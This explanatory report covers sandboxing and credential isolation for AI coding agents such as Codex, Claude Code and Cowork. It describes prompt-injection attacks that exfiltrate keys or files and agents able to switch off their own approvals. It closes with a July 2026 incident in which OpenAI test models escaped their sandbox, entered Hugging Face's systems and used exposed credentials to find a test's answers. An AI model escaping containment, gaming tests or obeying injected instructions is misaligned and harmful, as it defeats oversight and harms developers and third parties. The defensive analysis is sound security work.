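OpenAI's Codex uses the same two operating-system tools but has stricter network defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a developer's computer have no network access until she turns it on. They then have unrestricted access unless she also turns on a separate feature with rules that allow or deny destinations. A rule that denies access always overrides one that allows it, as in Cedar. Codex also makes its own settings folder and the project's version-control data read-only, so its agent can't switch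 off its own approvals the way Copilot's could.

Both products let commands run outside the sandbox. Codex asks the developer first, and has a full-access mode that removes the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get a command past that process. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office workers, ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so commands could not leave the sandbox. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working and could not show users what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent runs is still inside.

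A sandbox also gives no protection until it starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the developer had said whether she trusted it. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for her answer before reading the project's settings.

Many developers may run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and fewer than 40% said they used a sandbox. He recruited respondents mainly through his own contacts and university, and calls the result anecdotal. Codex applies its sandbox by default, so some respondents may have used one without knowing it.

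### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the confined program can reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and the network. Programs use system calls to request access to these. The programs on a computer normally share one kernel, so a flaw in it can let a confined program break out.

Process restrictions, which Claude Code and Codex use on developers' machines, let a program run on the host's kernel but have the kernel refuse certain requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) splits enforcement between the kernel and a supervising program. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. The supervising program handles checks that depend on changing information, such as which address a website's name currently points to. If neither can check a request reliably,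 Sandlock refuses it. The design assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaw.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of processes and the network, but the program still runs on the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes ordinary containers as too weak for agent-generated code, because one flaw in that kernel is enough for the code to escape.

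gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, known as a user-space kernel, and handles system calls on the container's behalf, so the confined code can reach much less of the real one. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on claude.ai.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. It shares the host's hardware and hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. An attacker who controls the microVM's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. *Tide* (2026) describes microVMs such as Firecracker and Kata Containers as the preferred sandbox on hosted agent platforms.

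WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside a small runtime. The runtime confines each program to its own memory and gives it only the functions that the host offers. The program and its host share the runtime, so this isolation depends on the runtime having no flaws. WebAssembly suits small, self-contained code better than it suits a coding agent, which needs ordinary compilers and test tools. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) notes that WebAssembly's tooling and platform support are often limited.

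All of these protect the host from the program, whereas confidential computing protects a program from its host.

The usual ranking puts virtual machines at the top and containers well below, based more on arguments about design than on measured escape rates. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) pointed out in June that the benchmark for whether language models can escape a sandbox covered only Docker-style containers, and that gVisor and Firecracker had no equivalent. Prasakis, who chose a microVM for his own sandbox, accepts that containers are weaker but thinks a comparison with Seatbelt depends on the attacks considered. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own product when hostile customers share a machine.

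Anthropic's virtual machines, gVisor and system-call filters held up, while components that it had written itself failed. This suggests that the type of sandbox is often not the weakest point. Stronger isolation also hinders defenders, because a company's security software cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

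### Start-up time and cost

*Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a new sandbox took to answer its first web request. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper from the sandbox vendor Edera, measured start-up time on different equipment.

| Isolation | Segarra and colleagues (median) | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3.3 ms | not given |
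| Docker container | not given | 570 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 680 ms |
| Kata Containers | not given | 1,900 ms |
| Firecracker, started afresh | 1,055 ms | 2,400 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | not given |

The order is the same in both studies, but the times differ by a factor of two to four, so a single figure means little without knowing what the test included. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) reports just over 150 milliseconds for a fresh Firecracker machine and 9.1 milliseconds for Hyperlight Wasm, which runs WebAssembly inside a tiny virtual machine. Wang and Zheng measured about 6 milliseconds to run a trivial command in Sandlock, which uses process restrictions. The sandbox added 5 of those milliseconds. Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the command.

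Startup time matters more when the agent needs new sandboxes often. Suppose it runs 200 commands in a session. Based on Segarra and colleagues' figures, starting a fresh Firecracker machine for every command would add about 3.5 minutes, and restoring each one from a snapshot would add about 14 seconds. Sandlock would add one second. If all 200 commands share one virtual machine, startup adds only about a second in total, but anything an attacker plants there survives until the session ends.

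A snapshot is a saved copy of a running machine's memory. It must not contain one customer's code or data if another customer will use it. Each restored machine must also reseed its random number generator, because machines restored from the same snapshot could otherwise generate the same secret keys.

A sandbox's start-up time is a poor guide to its overhead once it is running. Segarra and colleagues found that a small web request to a sandbox that was already running took 0.12 milliseconds with a plain process, 0.24 with Firecracker and 0.39 with gVisor. They also replayed a minute of real cloud traffic, starting a new sandbox for every request, and estimated that the full load would need one server with plain processes, 100 with Firecracker and 500 with gVisor. The test program did little besides start, so the gap would be far smaller for agents that work for an hour.

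For many tasks, the choice of sandbox hardly affects startup time. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting a container with three common data-analysis packages that were not already on the machine took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot with one of these packages already in memory took under half a second.

The same study shows why operators find it hard to cut off the network. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent went on after its first step to use packages it had not used before. A sandbox that goes offline after setup will block some of those sessions, unless the operator guessed which packages to install during setup.

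### A hijacked agent and a key

Suppose the airline's developers use a coding agent to maintain its website. While updating a package, the agent reads a poisoned file in it that contains instructions to find a developer's key for the live servers and send it to a stranger. The key is in the developer's home folder, outside the project. In this example, a file limit confines the agent's reading and writing to the project, so it can't read the key, and a network limit blocks unapproved destinations.

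| Limits in force | Can the agent read the key? | Can it send data to the stranger? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Anything the developer could do |
| Files only | No | Yes | Steal the project's code and any password stored in it |
| Network only | Yes | No | Change files outside the project so that code runs later without the sandbox |
| Both | No | No | Damage the project or add harmful code to it |

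If a sandbox limits only network access, an agent can still steal a key stored outside the project, though it takes longer. The agent can alter a file that the developer's computer runs at her next login, and the code in that file will then have her full network access. Limiting only file access protects the key, but the agent can still send out anything inside the project.

A sandbox's file limits may be weaker than those in the table. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox allows reads and restricts writes, so by default only the network limit stops code from sending the key to the stranger. Codex can make chosen files unreadable, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends this for local secrets, but the developer has to list the files.

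In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but also asked Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. An injection detector had little to detect because the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would protect the credentials in such a case.

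Some tasks need both private files and the internet. Wang and Zheng handle these by splitting the work into stages with different limits. One stage reads the private data without a network connection, and another uses the network without seeing that data. The developer has to find a split that works, and a hijacked stage can still pass misleading text to the next.

### Short-lived credentials and a proxy that holds the real ones

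An agent often needs to use a credential, for instance to save its changes on GitHub. Giving it the developer's own GitHub token would undo much of the protection, since the sandbox has to let traffic to GitHub through. In the hosted version of Claude Code, the real token stays outside:

1. The agent gets a temporary substitute credential with narrow permissions.
2. It sends its changes and the substitute to a proxy outside the sandbox.
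3. The proxy checks the substitute, the project and the branch, which is a separate line of changes within the project.
4. If everything matches, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the changes to GitHub.

A thief who copied the substitute credential would not have the developer's token. But a hijacked agent can still push harmful code to the permitted branch through the proxy, so somebody has to review that branch before it goes live.

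Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives its virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login. The token's short life helps most when a copy turns up later in a log or forgotten file, and less during an attack. An hour-long token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. That is plenty of time for an automated attack, so what the token permits matters more than when it expires.

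The hosted version of Codex handles secrets more simply. It makes them available while it installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent works offline by default. Removing the secrets prevents the agent from leaking them, but also from running tests that need them.

### Harm through permitted routes

A sandbox does not stop an agent from doing harm through a tool it is allowed to use. If the airline ran its customer assistant in a microVM, a hijacked model could still request an undeserved refund through an approved tool, and the rule engine would still have to stop it. In Cowork, add-on tools that users install on their own computers run outside the virtual machine, so its limits do not apply to them.

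An attacker can also exploit an approved website in ways its owner doesn't expect. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked only the destination, much as EchoLeak's last layer checked only the server's name. The proxy now rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that lacks the session's own token. Anthropic advises developers to treat each approved address as permission to use everything the site offers.

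A coding agent's ordinary work is writing code, so its sandbox is meant to let it change files inside the project. One of those changes could add a back door to the airline's payment page. The back door does its damage later, when someone runs the page on a live server with real privileges.

### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. No outside attacker had hijacked them. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

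Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose models were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets on its site, and had checked that its published software was clean. It was still working out whether the incident had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI's later technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and that the incident did not affect OpenAI's own customer data. The models had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials that other people had exposed online.

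The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and contacted the company the next day. OpenAI accepts that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

Hugging Face closed the routes the models had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI shut down the prototype and encrypted it. It now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxed code can still reach, so that none offers an easier way out.

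OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and is building tools to stop a test quickly. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. The company made that judgement already knowing the details of the incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one.
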